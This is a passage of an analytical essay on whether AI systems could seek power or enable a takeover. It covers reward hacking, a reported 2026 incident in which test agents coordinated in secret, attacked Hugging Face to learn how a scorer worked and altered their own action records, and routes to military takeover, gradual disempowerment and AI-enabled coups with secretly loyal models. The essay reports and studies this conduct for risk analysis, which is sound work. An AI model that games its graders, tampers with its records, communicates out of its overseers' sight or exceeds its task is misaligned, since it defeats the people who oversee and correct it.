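Another objection uses a thought experiment in which engineers replace the agent's single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because any intelligent agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour. This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. The factory's three products could count as one for the same reason.

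Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values shows much about how the agent was likely to turn out. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her, and it isn't luck that he has this preference. There are many more crimes he could commit than kindnesses he could do, but that doesn't make him any more likely to become a criminal. He thinks the same would be true of an AI with a reasonable capacity for moral learning.

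For evidence of that capacity, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. Thorstad contrasts this with the usual examples of training gone wrong, such as a simple game-playing agent that was supposed to open chests but learned to hoard keys.

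A defender of the argument can reply that a system may understand a limit without keeping to it. A chatbot can easily give the right answer to a hypothetical question, so a better test is what it does when breaking a rule would help it succeed. The defender can also question the standard of proof. Thorstad shows that these arguments do not establish that catastrophic power-seeking is likely among a wide range of agents, but a single very capable system might be enough to cause a disaster. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

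### Do trained systems have lasting goals?

A program that recommends a furnace temperature and then stops has no use for land or a backup power supply. If AI remained a collection of such tools, instrumental convergence would hardly apply to it. Tarsney notes that language models on their own are closer to tools than to agents, but developers can build them into systems that make plans and carry them out. The factory's owners have a strong incentive to want such systems, because people have to act on a tool's recommendations, and the purpose of the project is to do without those people.

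Owners could also limit the goal. A system told to make 1,000 robots by March and then stop gains little from a mine that would open in June. Bostrom points out that even an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recount them, because each count makes it slightly more certain of success. But he adds that this happens only if using the extra resources has no downside for the AI. Suppose that another count would reduce the chance of a mistake from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The AI would stop if its goal included a penalty for using electricity that outweighed this improvement. Limited goals are therefore a promising safeguard, but "expand production" sets no limit. The owners could divide it into yearly targets, but this would make it harder to plan mines and power stations that take several years to build.

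Obedience may be a better safeguard. If a system's strongest goal is to do what its owners currently want, including stopping, being switched off doesn't conflict with that goal. The tendency to preserve goals that Bostrom describes would then help the owners, because it would give the system a reason to stay obedient. But training might instil a goal that only resembles obedience, such as getting good marks from whoever is checking.

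Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems may learn to pursue whatever is measured instead of what people want. If training rewards high scores rather than real help, a model can do well by learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that honest work on a difficult task passes the grader 60 per cent of the time, and that cheating passes whenever the grader doesn't catch it. Training then favours cheating if the grader catches less than 40 per cent of it. If the task is impossible, honest work never passes, so training favours any cheating that the grader sometimes misses.

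A system that wants high scores doesn't necessarily want power, because it can get most of its scores by doing the work. But it has a reason to learn how the grader works, and to control the grader if possible. It could do both even if it had no plans beyond its current task.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in the attack.

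The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into by the method the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the right answers. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have simply submitted their answers.

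This is very close to what Christiano fears, and also a small case of instrumental convergence. Nobody had asked the agents to gain access to other computers or build an organisation, but both seemed useful for getting a passing score. Some agents acted as coordinators and gave out hundreds of assignments. One passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a larger budget, so the project could outlast a single agent.

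The incident fits the theory less well on self-preservation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the group. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration, which might explain this. Bostrom had also expected that software agents, which can copy themselves exactly, might care less about any one copy's survival than about their shared goal.

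The agents' reasoning also bears on Thorstad's argument, because moral understanding didn't stop most of them from joining the attack. METR found that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90 per cent took part. The copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong describes one that refused because it judged the activity to be malicious.

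The goal that METR describes would have ended with the test, so it doesn't show that these agents wanted to rule anything. METR found that agents had altered the records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, but these changes were small trials, and the reasoning that investigators saw was about fooling the scorer, not people. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Its investigation covered events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI reports that agents compromised OpenAI's systems after that. The investigators also had to use one of the two models that took part in the attack to read most of the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

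Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, speaking for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Her main reasons are the scale of the cooperation, the ambition of the projects and the attempts to tamper with records. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. A commenter on her post suggests that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, a simpler explanation than "rogue agency".

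The commenter's simpler explanation fits METR's evidence better, and Cotra's estimate of the remaining distance is hard to check. But the commenter's explanation isn't very reassuring, because Omohundro and Bostrom assumed only a system that tries hard to achieve its goal. These agents had a few days and a test to pass, whereas a factory system with the same disposition would have years and would gain much more by controlling the people who measured its output.

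## Could it overpower governments and armed forces?

Suppose the factory system pursued lasting control instead of a pass mark. With no weapons of its own, it would need a way past governments' armed forces. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) describes three routes: taking over weapons that armed forces already have, building its own arsenal, or getting the armed forces to stand down. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the research institute GovAI, grants that no single obstacle on these routes is insurmountable, but thinks there are so many that a takeover is improbable.

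### Taking over existing weapons

The United States has more than 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of tanks and combat aircraft, and hundreds of warships. Steckler points out that people operate and guard this equipment, and that most of it is not connected to the internet. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most drones that armies call "AI-enabled" still have human pilots, and a crew has to switch them on or launch them.

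He is convincing about a sudden attack, but less so about a long one. Helicopters need fuel and spare parts, which come from civilian firms that take orders and plan deliveries on networked computers. By disrupting those computers, an AI could deprive an army of much of its strength without destroying any weapons. But the AI's data centres need the same power grid and many of the same suppliers, so an AI that still depended on the civilian economy couldn't cut off an army's supplies for long without losing its own.

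An AI could command the weapons directly only if armed forces replaced much of their equipment and then handed over the controls. Steckler expects both to be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made horse cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks from the 1970s in its nuclear command system until 2019.

Software spreads faster than equipment. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through a platform made by Palantir. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base that worked on "courses of action", the alternative plans a commander chooses from. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) says that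 AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but that most military AI systems are still narrow tools that help people process data, and that the faster strikes haven't brought strategic success.

A system that only gives advice can still have a lot of influence if nobody has time to check its advice. An officer who has to approve 240 recommended targets in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, so the software largely determines the decisions even though the officer makes all of them.

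Competition could push armed forces to rely more on AI. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. She expects every country's military to eventually depend entirely on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. She adds that if the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed.

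Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, agrees about the direction but not the speed. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that competition might force militaries to hand control to machines as war becomes too fast for human thought, but that this would take decades. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives a reason for delay. Commercial AI succeeds partly because the institutions around it suit it, and war may not offer such conditions. A company can standardise its warehouse shelves and barcodes to suit its software, but military software has to work while an enemy tries to make it fail.

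Steckler's study of military AI finds that a total war with a rival such as China would reduce most of the barriers. Political will would speed up research and shorten reviews, but mass production of autonomous drones would still need substitutes for Chinese parts, and those substitutes don't exist yet. Armies would also have to redesign their training, supply and doctrine.

This finding weakens his argument from the number of obstacles, because a long list of obstacles gives much less protection if one event can remove most of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a takeover has to get past slow procurement, cautious commanders and strict testing, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of giving way. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them give way is 2.7 per cent. Now suppose there is a 25 per cent chance of a major war, and each obstacle has a 90 per cent chance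 of giving way in a war and 10 per cent otherwise. Each still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all three give way rises to about 18 per cent.

### Winning by numbers

An AI might not need to be cleverer than people if there were enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, made this argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training an AI takes far more computing than running one copy, so whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run a great many copies:

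copies running for a year = operations used in training ÷ (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

For example, if training took 10³⁰ operations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ a second, the computers could run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate was several hundred million, which would be more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

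His estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because he made it before today's AI agents existed, used an older report by Cotra, and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. A rough check against present computing capacity is possible using a forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario, puts the cost of the world's active AI computing in 2026 at $1 trillion, with $200 billion of it at the leading company. In Binder's model of automated industry, a $425,000 server replaces about 130 workers. At that rate, all the world's AI computers could replace about 300 million workers, and the leading company's about 60 million.

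Karnofsky's figure is therefore about right for the whole world's computers and several times too high for one company's. But Binder's figure of 130 workers is very uncertain. If a copy needed a hundred times as much computing, all the world's AI computers could replace only about 3 million people. Most of those computers are also serving paying customers, who would notice if the service stopped.

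Karnofsky compares the AI copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. They could earn money, do research and pay people on Earth to act for them. This is a better comparison than soldiers, which is misleading because copies can't physically hold territory. Karnofsky expects people to object that we could unplug the servers. He answers that AI systems would by then be working throughout the economy, and that a large enough population of them would probably find some way to protect itself.

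Rival AI systems might also protect us from one another. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs cooperate against humans, because the threat then depends on their total numbers and resources. That is true, but it assumes the AIs would cooperate, which is what the argument most needs to show. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that hundreds of agents can cooperate on an attack, but those agents all belonged to one company and were taking the same test. Systems from rival companies might have less in common, and one of them could gain its owners' trust by exposing the others. Cooperation between rivals is possible, but there is much less evidence for it.

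### Building an arsenal in secret

Steckler suggests that an AI could make its own weapons by building automated factories, taking over existing ones, or persuading enough people to do the work. Doing any of this secretly on a large scale would be extremely difficult.

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that an AI could be better than the best humans at nearly everything. But in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), Kaveh objects that people who predict extinction treat the physical world as if it could be hacked like a computer. Kaveh argues that hauling enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that the logistics of preparing a worldwide attack without detection would be impossible.

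The growth rates for automated industry support his point about time. Suppose a hidden network starts with $10 billion of equipment and needs $10 trillion of it to fight a great power. It would have to double in size ten times, which would take between seven and a half and twelve years at Binder's main estimate of one doubling every nine months to 1.2 years. Even that assumes it could buy whatever it couldn't make and nobody would ask why. Meanwhile, it would have to hide its mines, power stations and lorries from satellites, tax inspectors and people living nearby.

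Kaveh also rejects the comparison with a novice facing a top chess program, because the physical world has friction and material bottlenecks and a chessboard doesn't. Chess players also start with equal pieces. A good club player would usually beat a far stronger opponent who began without a queen and both rooks, because skill can make up for only so much missing material. An AI at war with the world's armies would begin with almost no forces of its own, so its chances would depend mostly on whether people had given it some.

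### Building it with permission

In *AI 2027*, people give an AI nearly everything it needs to take power from them. In September 2027, the best AI at a fictional company, OpenBrain, turns out to be working against its makers. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. It then designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to it and soon advises ministers and generals.

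Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it chooses to make itself useful and wait. December 2027 is probably the last month people have a plausible chance of keeping control. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same case about the US in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans all production and officials waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs build the factories, following instructions from their phones and glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity.

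The two AIs then arrange a peace treaty under which a shared successor replaces them. The successor serves the AIs' goals, though people believe it serves both countries. By early 2030 it has filled the zones with robots and gotten permission to expand into areas where people live. It kills nearly everyone only in mid-2030, when it finds them in the way.

This answers half of Kaveh's objection. Nobody has to hide the lorries, because governments invited them and investors paid for them. Only the AI's intentions and the final attack have to stay secret. *AI 2027* also explains that the AI spreads easily through government and the armed forces because people wanted to use it there anyway.

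Kaveh's point about time is still persuasive. In the scenario, the zones are making a million new robots a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028. Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030. The comparison isn't exact, because the scenario includes many kinds of robots and a superintelligence manages their production, but the scenario still looks several years too fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that when they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

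The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a broader complaint in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, that each step of the story is less likely than the one before to happen on time, and that the story's causes become less plausible as it goes on. Any long and detailed story is unlikely to come true exactly, and Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote a second ending, in which people slow down and stay in control. Premise 1 depends on the order of events, in which people build the industry before the AI turns on them. That order would be just as dangerous if it took thirty years instead of three.

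### Getting armed forces to stand down

An AI wouldn't have to defeat an army that had orders not to fight. Steckler imagines it threatening, extorting or cajoling political and military leaders into giving such orders, or gaining control of something so dangerous that nobody dared to resist, such as America's nuclear arsenal. Scharre is deeply concerned about the use of AI in nuclear systems. Keeping AI away from nuclear command is an obvious precaution, and its drawbacks are small compared with the danger.

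Orders work only if soldiers accept them. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle told the army in a broadcast not to obey them, and conscripts who heard him on their transistor radios refused to cooperate. The revolt collapsed within days. A message can therefore stop an army with almost no fighting, but this one came from a man the soldiers already regarded as their lawful commander.

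An AI that issued threats would have no authority over the armed forces, and open threats might unite people against it. Influence over the people who do have authority would be far more useful. Slow procurement and a cautious military culture give little protection, because an army that obeys its civilian leaders will also obey them when they are following an AI's advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid assuming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5, the AI in their scenario, lobbies and trades favours as people do, and they say their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

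That seems too modest. An ordinary lobbyist faces other lobbyists, and an AI would too if rival companies, unions and suspicious politicians had their own advisers. To succeed, Agent-5 has to be either much better than all of them or the source of everyone's advice. The second is easier to imagine, because officials in many departments could choose the same system simply because it was the best.

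### Losing control without a fight

Critics have shown that a sudden seizure of power would be hard, at least while people operate the weapons and run the economy. Proponents can reply that people may gradually hand control of both to AI, because each step makes money or seems to make the country safer.

The factory system's owners might begin by approving every purchase, then, after a few years of good results, approve only a monthly summary. Rival firms that still check everything fall behind, so they stop too. The government asks the system to manage a port and then the electricity grid, and the army, which already buys drones from the system, lets it schedule repairs. Each step is sensible by itself. People still sign the decisions, but to reject one they would need staff who could work out an alternative, and most of those staff have retired.

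Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this process gradual disempowerment in 2025. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did the work, produced the revenue and fought the wars, people would lose most of the bargaining power that makes institutions serve them. This could happen without a battle or an AI that wants power. Some political scientists see a mild version in countries funded by oil, where rulers who don't need to tax their citizens have less reason to listen to them. People might still vote, but their votes would have little effect if officials no longer knew how to carry out a different policy.

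Taking control back also becomes more expensive. If AI does a share *a* of essential work, and people could take over a share *b* of that work in time, then switching the AI off reduces essential output by

a × (1 − b)

If AI does 10 per cent of the work and people could quickly take over half of that, switching it off would leave 5 per cent of the work undone, which is about as bad as a severe recession. If AI does 90 per cent and people could take over only a tenth of that, 81 per cent would go undone and many people would starve. A government might accept a recession because it suspected the AI was plotting, but it would accept a famine only if it were almost certain, and a careful AI would keep the evidence ambiguous.

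Giving an AI more control improves its chance of winning a fight, but also lets it achieve more of its goal by obeying, so its incentive to fight could rise or fall. An AI that already runs most industry might win easily but have little left to gain. It would have a reason to fight if the remaining humans limited its growth, as they do at the end of *AI 2027*, but it might never fight if its goals were more modest.

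The best objection is that a gradual process gives people time to change their minds. Steckler expects the physical obstacles to take years to remove, and the world to become more aware of AI's dangers in the meantime. Countries do sometimes give up technologies they rely on. Germany got about 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000 and closed its last reactors in 2023. But the phase-out took more than twenty years, and Germany had other sources of power. A country that wanted to stop using AI would similarly need people who still knew how to do the work, and it would have to keep training them while they cost more than the machines.

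Gradual handover is therefore a good answer to critics who say that an AI could never beat an army, but proponents must then show that governments, companies and armed forces would repeatedly agree to hand over control for years without keeping a workable way to take it back. Economic pressure makes that plausible in much of civilian life. It is less plausible in the armed forces, which change slowly and train their people to expect betrayal, unless a war or the fear of one makes them move faster.

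### Ruling people and killing them

Much of the public argument is about whether AI will kill everyone, which is much harder than taking control. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that the human species might not exist in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that even if machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how that led to human extinction. Marcus has never seen a sophisticated explanation, and he thinks people who make such predictions know nothing about how war works. Kaveh complains that these people write tens of thousands of words about computer science and then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs.

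They are right that extinction needs its own argument. An AI that wanted to survive could not kill everyone until it was self-sufficient. Even in *AI 2027*, people lose control at the end of 2027, but most of them live until mid-2030, after the robots have taken over industry. An AI population that could deliberately cause extinction and survive it is probably about fifty years away if Lee is right about self-sufficiency, but could be possible within ten if Cotra is right.

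An AI could take control long before machines could replace human workers, because a ruler only needs people to obey. Lee accepts that this is possible in theory. The objections about hauling material and building a machine civilisation don't apply here, since people would still do the hauling. They could also strike, at least until robots could do all the work. After that, their survival would depend on the AI's goals.

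## Could a small group use such a system to take power?

When an AI obeys its owners, everyone else's safety depends on what the owners want. This branch of the argument doesn't depend on the AI being misaligned, and it skips the hardest step in an AI takeover, getting weapons. A president or a general already commands an army and mainly needs soldiers who will use force against their own country.

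### People who can refuse

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out their decrees, and workers to fund both. All these people can refuse, as the conscripts in Algiers did in 1961.

Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, each with a 95 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 go along is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If machines replace all but three of them, the chance rises to 86 per cent.

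Real officers watch one another when deciding whether to join a coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson recommends Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as attempts to create a shared belief about who will win. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so most join the side they expect everyone else to join. If fifty officers think a coup has already succeeded, they may all go along with it, but a few public refusals at the start can stop it.

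Copies of an AI model would be more alike than any group of officers. A thousand robots running the same software would probably all obey an illegal order or all refuse it, depending on how a few people had trained them. Automation could therefore make coups much easier or almost impossible.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, is about AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as weapons design and strategy, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. No army has such robots yet. The report identifies three risk factors.

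One way to take power is with an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the person in charge. This could happen without a plot. In one of the report's examples, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry because tension with a rival is rising. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't specify which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. AI could replace civil servants too. Governments leave many of their legal powers unused for lack of staff, and a president with unlimited cheap labour could enforce every minor rule, but only against opponents.

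Another is secret loyalty, where an AI seems to serve the army or the public but really serves someone else. The danger grows once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, because a hidden loyalty could then pass from one generation to the next with few people watching. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them. But in April 2025, Forethought's researchers judged such deception to be basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to slip into a leading model unnoticed. They accept that detection may improve as fast as concealment, but worry that the company with the best AI may be the only one able to check it.

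The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress became much faster, those months could mean an enormous gap in ability between internal and public models. A few people with sole access to the best systems could out-plan anyone trying to stop them and develop weapons without needing engineers who might report them.

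| Risk factor | Who could most easily exploit it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Heads of state and military commanders | AI that follows the law, and limits on how much military AI one person can command |
| Secret loyalty | Heads of AI companies | Independent audits of models and their training, and several suppliers of military AI |
| Exclusive access | Company executives and senior officials | Sharing abilities, or at least information about them, with several independent bodies |

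A plot to take power could succeed even if the AI were misaligned. If the AI only pretended to be loyal, the plotters might take power and then lose it to the AI.

A regime of this kind could also last much longer than an ordinary dictatorship. Dictators often fall when their allies desert them or their subjects stop working. A ruler whose machines did the work could ignore a strike and eventually replace even the people who helped with the coup.

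### Would the safeguards hold?

An army of machines that reliably refused to join a coup would be safer than an army of conscripts, but it is difficult to define a coup for them. In a constitutional crisis, two people may both claim to be the lawful president, and lawyers may disagree about who is right. Commanders will also be reluctant to buy weapons that judge the legality of orders in the middle of a battle.

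Forethought's researchers therefore also suggest some cruder limits. Fully autonomous weapons could be barred from firing on their own country's citizens, large groups of these weapons could require orders from several officers, and each weapon could have an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

One proposal that applies to the factory system is to oversee plants according to what they could make, rather than what their owners built them for. A factory that makes general-purpose robots and could quickly switch to weapons would need the same kind of oversight as an arms plant. That would cover much of a self-expanding industry, so it would be expensive, and owners would resist it. But without such a rule, a group could legally build most of an arsenal.

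A leader strong enough to stage a coup might remove the safeguards first. *AI-Enabled Coups* concedes this, but points out that other powerful people would notice and could resist, and that many people try to seize power only when they get an easy chance. This reply holds up well for opportunists but less well for a popular and determined president, who could remove the safeguards one at a time and give a plausible reason for each.

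### What is a two-year lead worth?

Rapid industrial growth would make a head start much more valuable. If output doubles every T years, a country that starts L years before an equal rival will have this many times the rival's output:

2^(L/T)

With yearly doubling, a two-year lead means four times the production, which is the figure Binder gives. His main range for the doubling time is nine months to 1.2 years. The same lead means about six times the production if doubling takes nine months, and about three times if it takes 1.2 years. In an economy growing at 3 per cent a year, it means only 6 per cent more.

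The advantage would take a while to appear. Binder expects the economy's first doubling to take more than four years, so a country two years into the build-out would have at most about 1.4 times its original output. The advantage would also depend on the country's starting size. If it began with half as much industry as its rival and doubled that every year for two years, it would end up only twice as large as the rival, even if the rival hadn't grown. Once the rival was growing at the same rate, the ratio would stop rising, although the gap in tons of steel or numbers of drones would keep widening.

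When would such a lead become military dominance? In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out what numbers are worth in a battle where every weapon can aim at any enemy weapon. Each side's strength is then proportional to

quality × number²

A force with four times as many drones of the same quality would be 16 times as strong, and could destroy the smaller force while losing about 3 per cent of its own drones. The smaller side could offset this with better technology, but its drones would have to be 16 times as effective.

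A larger number of weapons is less of an advantage in cities and mountains, where few can fire at once. The United States vastly outproduced North Vietnam and the Taliban but failed to defeat either, partly because voters grew tired of casualties. That would be less of a problem for a government with robot soldiers.

Nuclear weapons are a stronger objection. Suppose a rival can launch 200 warheads and the leader's defences stop 95 per cent of them. Ten still get through, and almost no war would be worth losing ten cities. To dominate such a rival, the leader would have to find nearly all its missiles, including those on submarines, or shoot nearly all of them down. Superhuman research and mass-produced interceptors might eventually make that possible, but a fourfold lead in output alone would not be enough. The same lead would probably be decisive against a neighbour without nuclear weapons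 or nuclear-armed allies.

A coup needs far less force than conquering another country. Some have succeeded with only a few battalions, because the rest of the army did not intervene. An industrial lead therefore matters less for seizing a government than for what the new rulers could do abroad. Forethought's researchers fear that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could end with its leaders in effective control of the world.

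### Could a company do it?

If Cotra is right that every country's military will one day depend entirely on AI, the company that supplied the AI might not need its own army to take power, because the government's army would already run on the company's software. The risk of a takeover would then depend as much on the company's intentions as on the generals'.

Building a private army would be much harder. A company with 1 per cent of its country's industry would need between six and seven doublings to match the other 99 per cent, even if everyone else stood still. At one doubling a year, the government would have more than six years to tax the company, break it up or take over its factories. *AI-Enabled Coups* includes a scenario in which a company shortens this period by inventing years' worth of technology in months and raising trillions of dollars. By the time the government acts against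 the monopoly, the company's robots can make weapons faster than the state can respond. That is possible only if slow experiments and construction delay the company much less than everyone else, and if officials let it build a huge industrial base without asking what the plants could make.

### Every state a petrostate?

Binder also expects citizens to lose their leverage over governments as taxpayers and soldiers, much as in gradual disempowerment. He compares them to the horses that engines replaced on farms and in cavalries, and warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", with rulers as free to ignore their people as rulers who live on oil revenue.

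The evidence about oil is weaker than this comparison suggests. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-exporting countries tended to be less democratic than others, after allowing for differences such as income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Many oil states were autocracies before they found any oil, so a simple comparison between countries can overstate oil's effect. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries that foreign companies had controlled.

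If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money, and institutions probably matter as well. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it remains one. A country with strong courts and widely shared ownership of its robots might therefore do much better than one where a few people owned them all.

But oil revenue replaces only taxes. An oil-rich king still needs soldiers, police and clerks, and must keep them content. Full automation could replace them too, so it might be worse than oil even if the resource curse is weak. No government has ever been able to manage without its people, so there is no direct evidence of how a government that could do so would treat them.

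### Rivals, leaks and elections

Having several competing AI developers would make it harder for a small group to take power. An army that bought from three of them could use each company's systems to check the others', and no executive would have sole access to the best AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends against merging the leading projects into one unless other dangers make it necessary. Rising costs could still reduce the number of developers, and so could a government that wanted a single secure project.

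Competition gives much less protection against a head of state, who can buy from whichever company sets the fewest conditions.

The risk of leaks helps protect the public as long as a plot needs many people. An AI company with thousands of staff would struggle to hide a disloyal model, because any engineer who worked on it might talk. That protection weakens as AI takes over the engineers' work. Companies could replace some of it by setting up their systems to alert outside bodies when someone asks for help with a coup, though whoever controlled the training might be able to remove that feature.

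Coups in mature democracies are very rare, although more than 200 succeeded elsewhere between 1950 and 2010. This record is reassuring about the near future, but soldiers' loyalty to the constitution is a large part of why mature democracies have had so few coups, and robots would have only the loyalties people gave them. Elections can remove a leader who is weakening the courts or the press, as long as the leader doesn't control the vote count or most of what voters hear. Courts depend on other people even more, since judges have no troops and their rulings work only if officials obey them.

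### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute, unrelated to any coup, raised the question of who may limit a government's use of AI. It involved one of Forethought's proposed safeguards, contract terms that restrict what governments do with AI they buy.

The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

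On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if the company did not agree within three days, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

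Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the government's reasons. An official memorandum cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to change Claude's guardrails. It also cited an executive whose questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad made the department doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute supports the government, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

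Both sides have valid concerns that Forethought's researchers would recognise. An army should worry about a supplier that can change how the army's AI systems behave, because such changes could introduce a secret loyalty, and the public should worry about a government that accepts no limits beyond laws written before such systems existed. Yet Anthropic's restrictions were a weak safeguard even before the dispute, because they were only written rules and the company could not see how the department used Claude.

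The case went to two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and gone beyond what the law allowed. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

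The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under a broader 2018 law. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the department's AI supply "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, since the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

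Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

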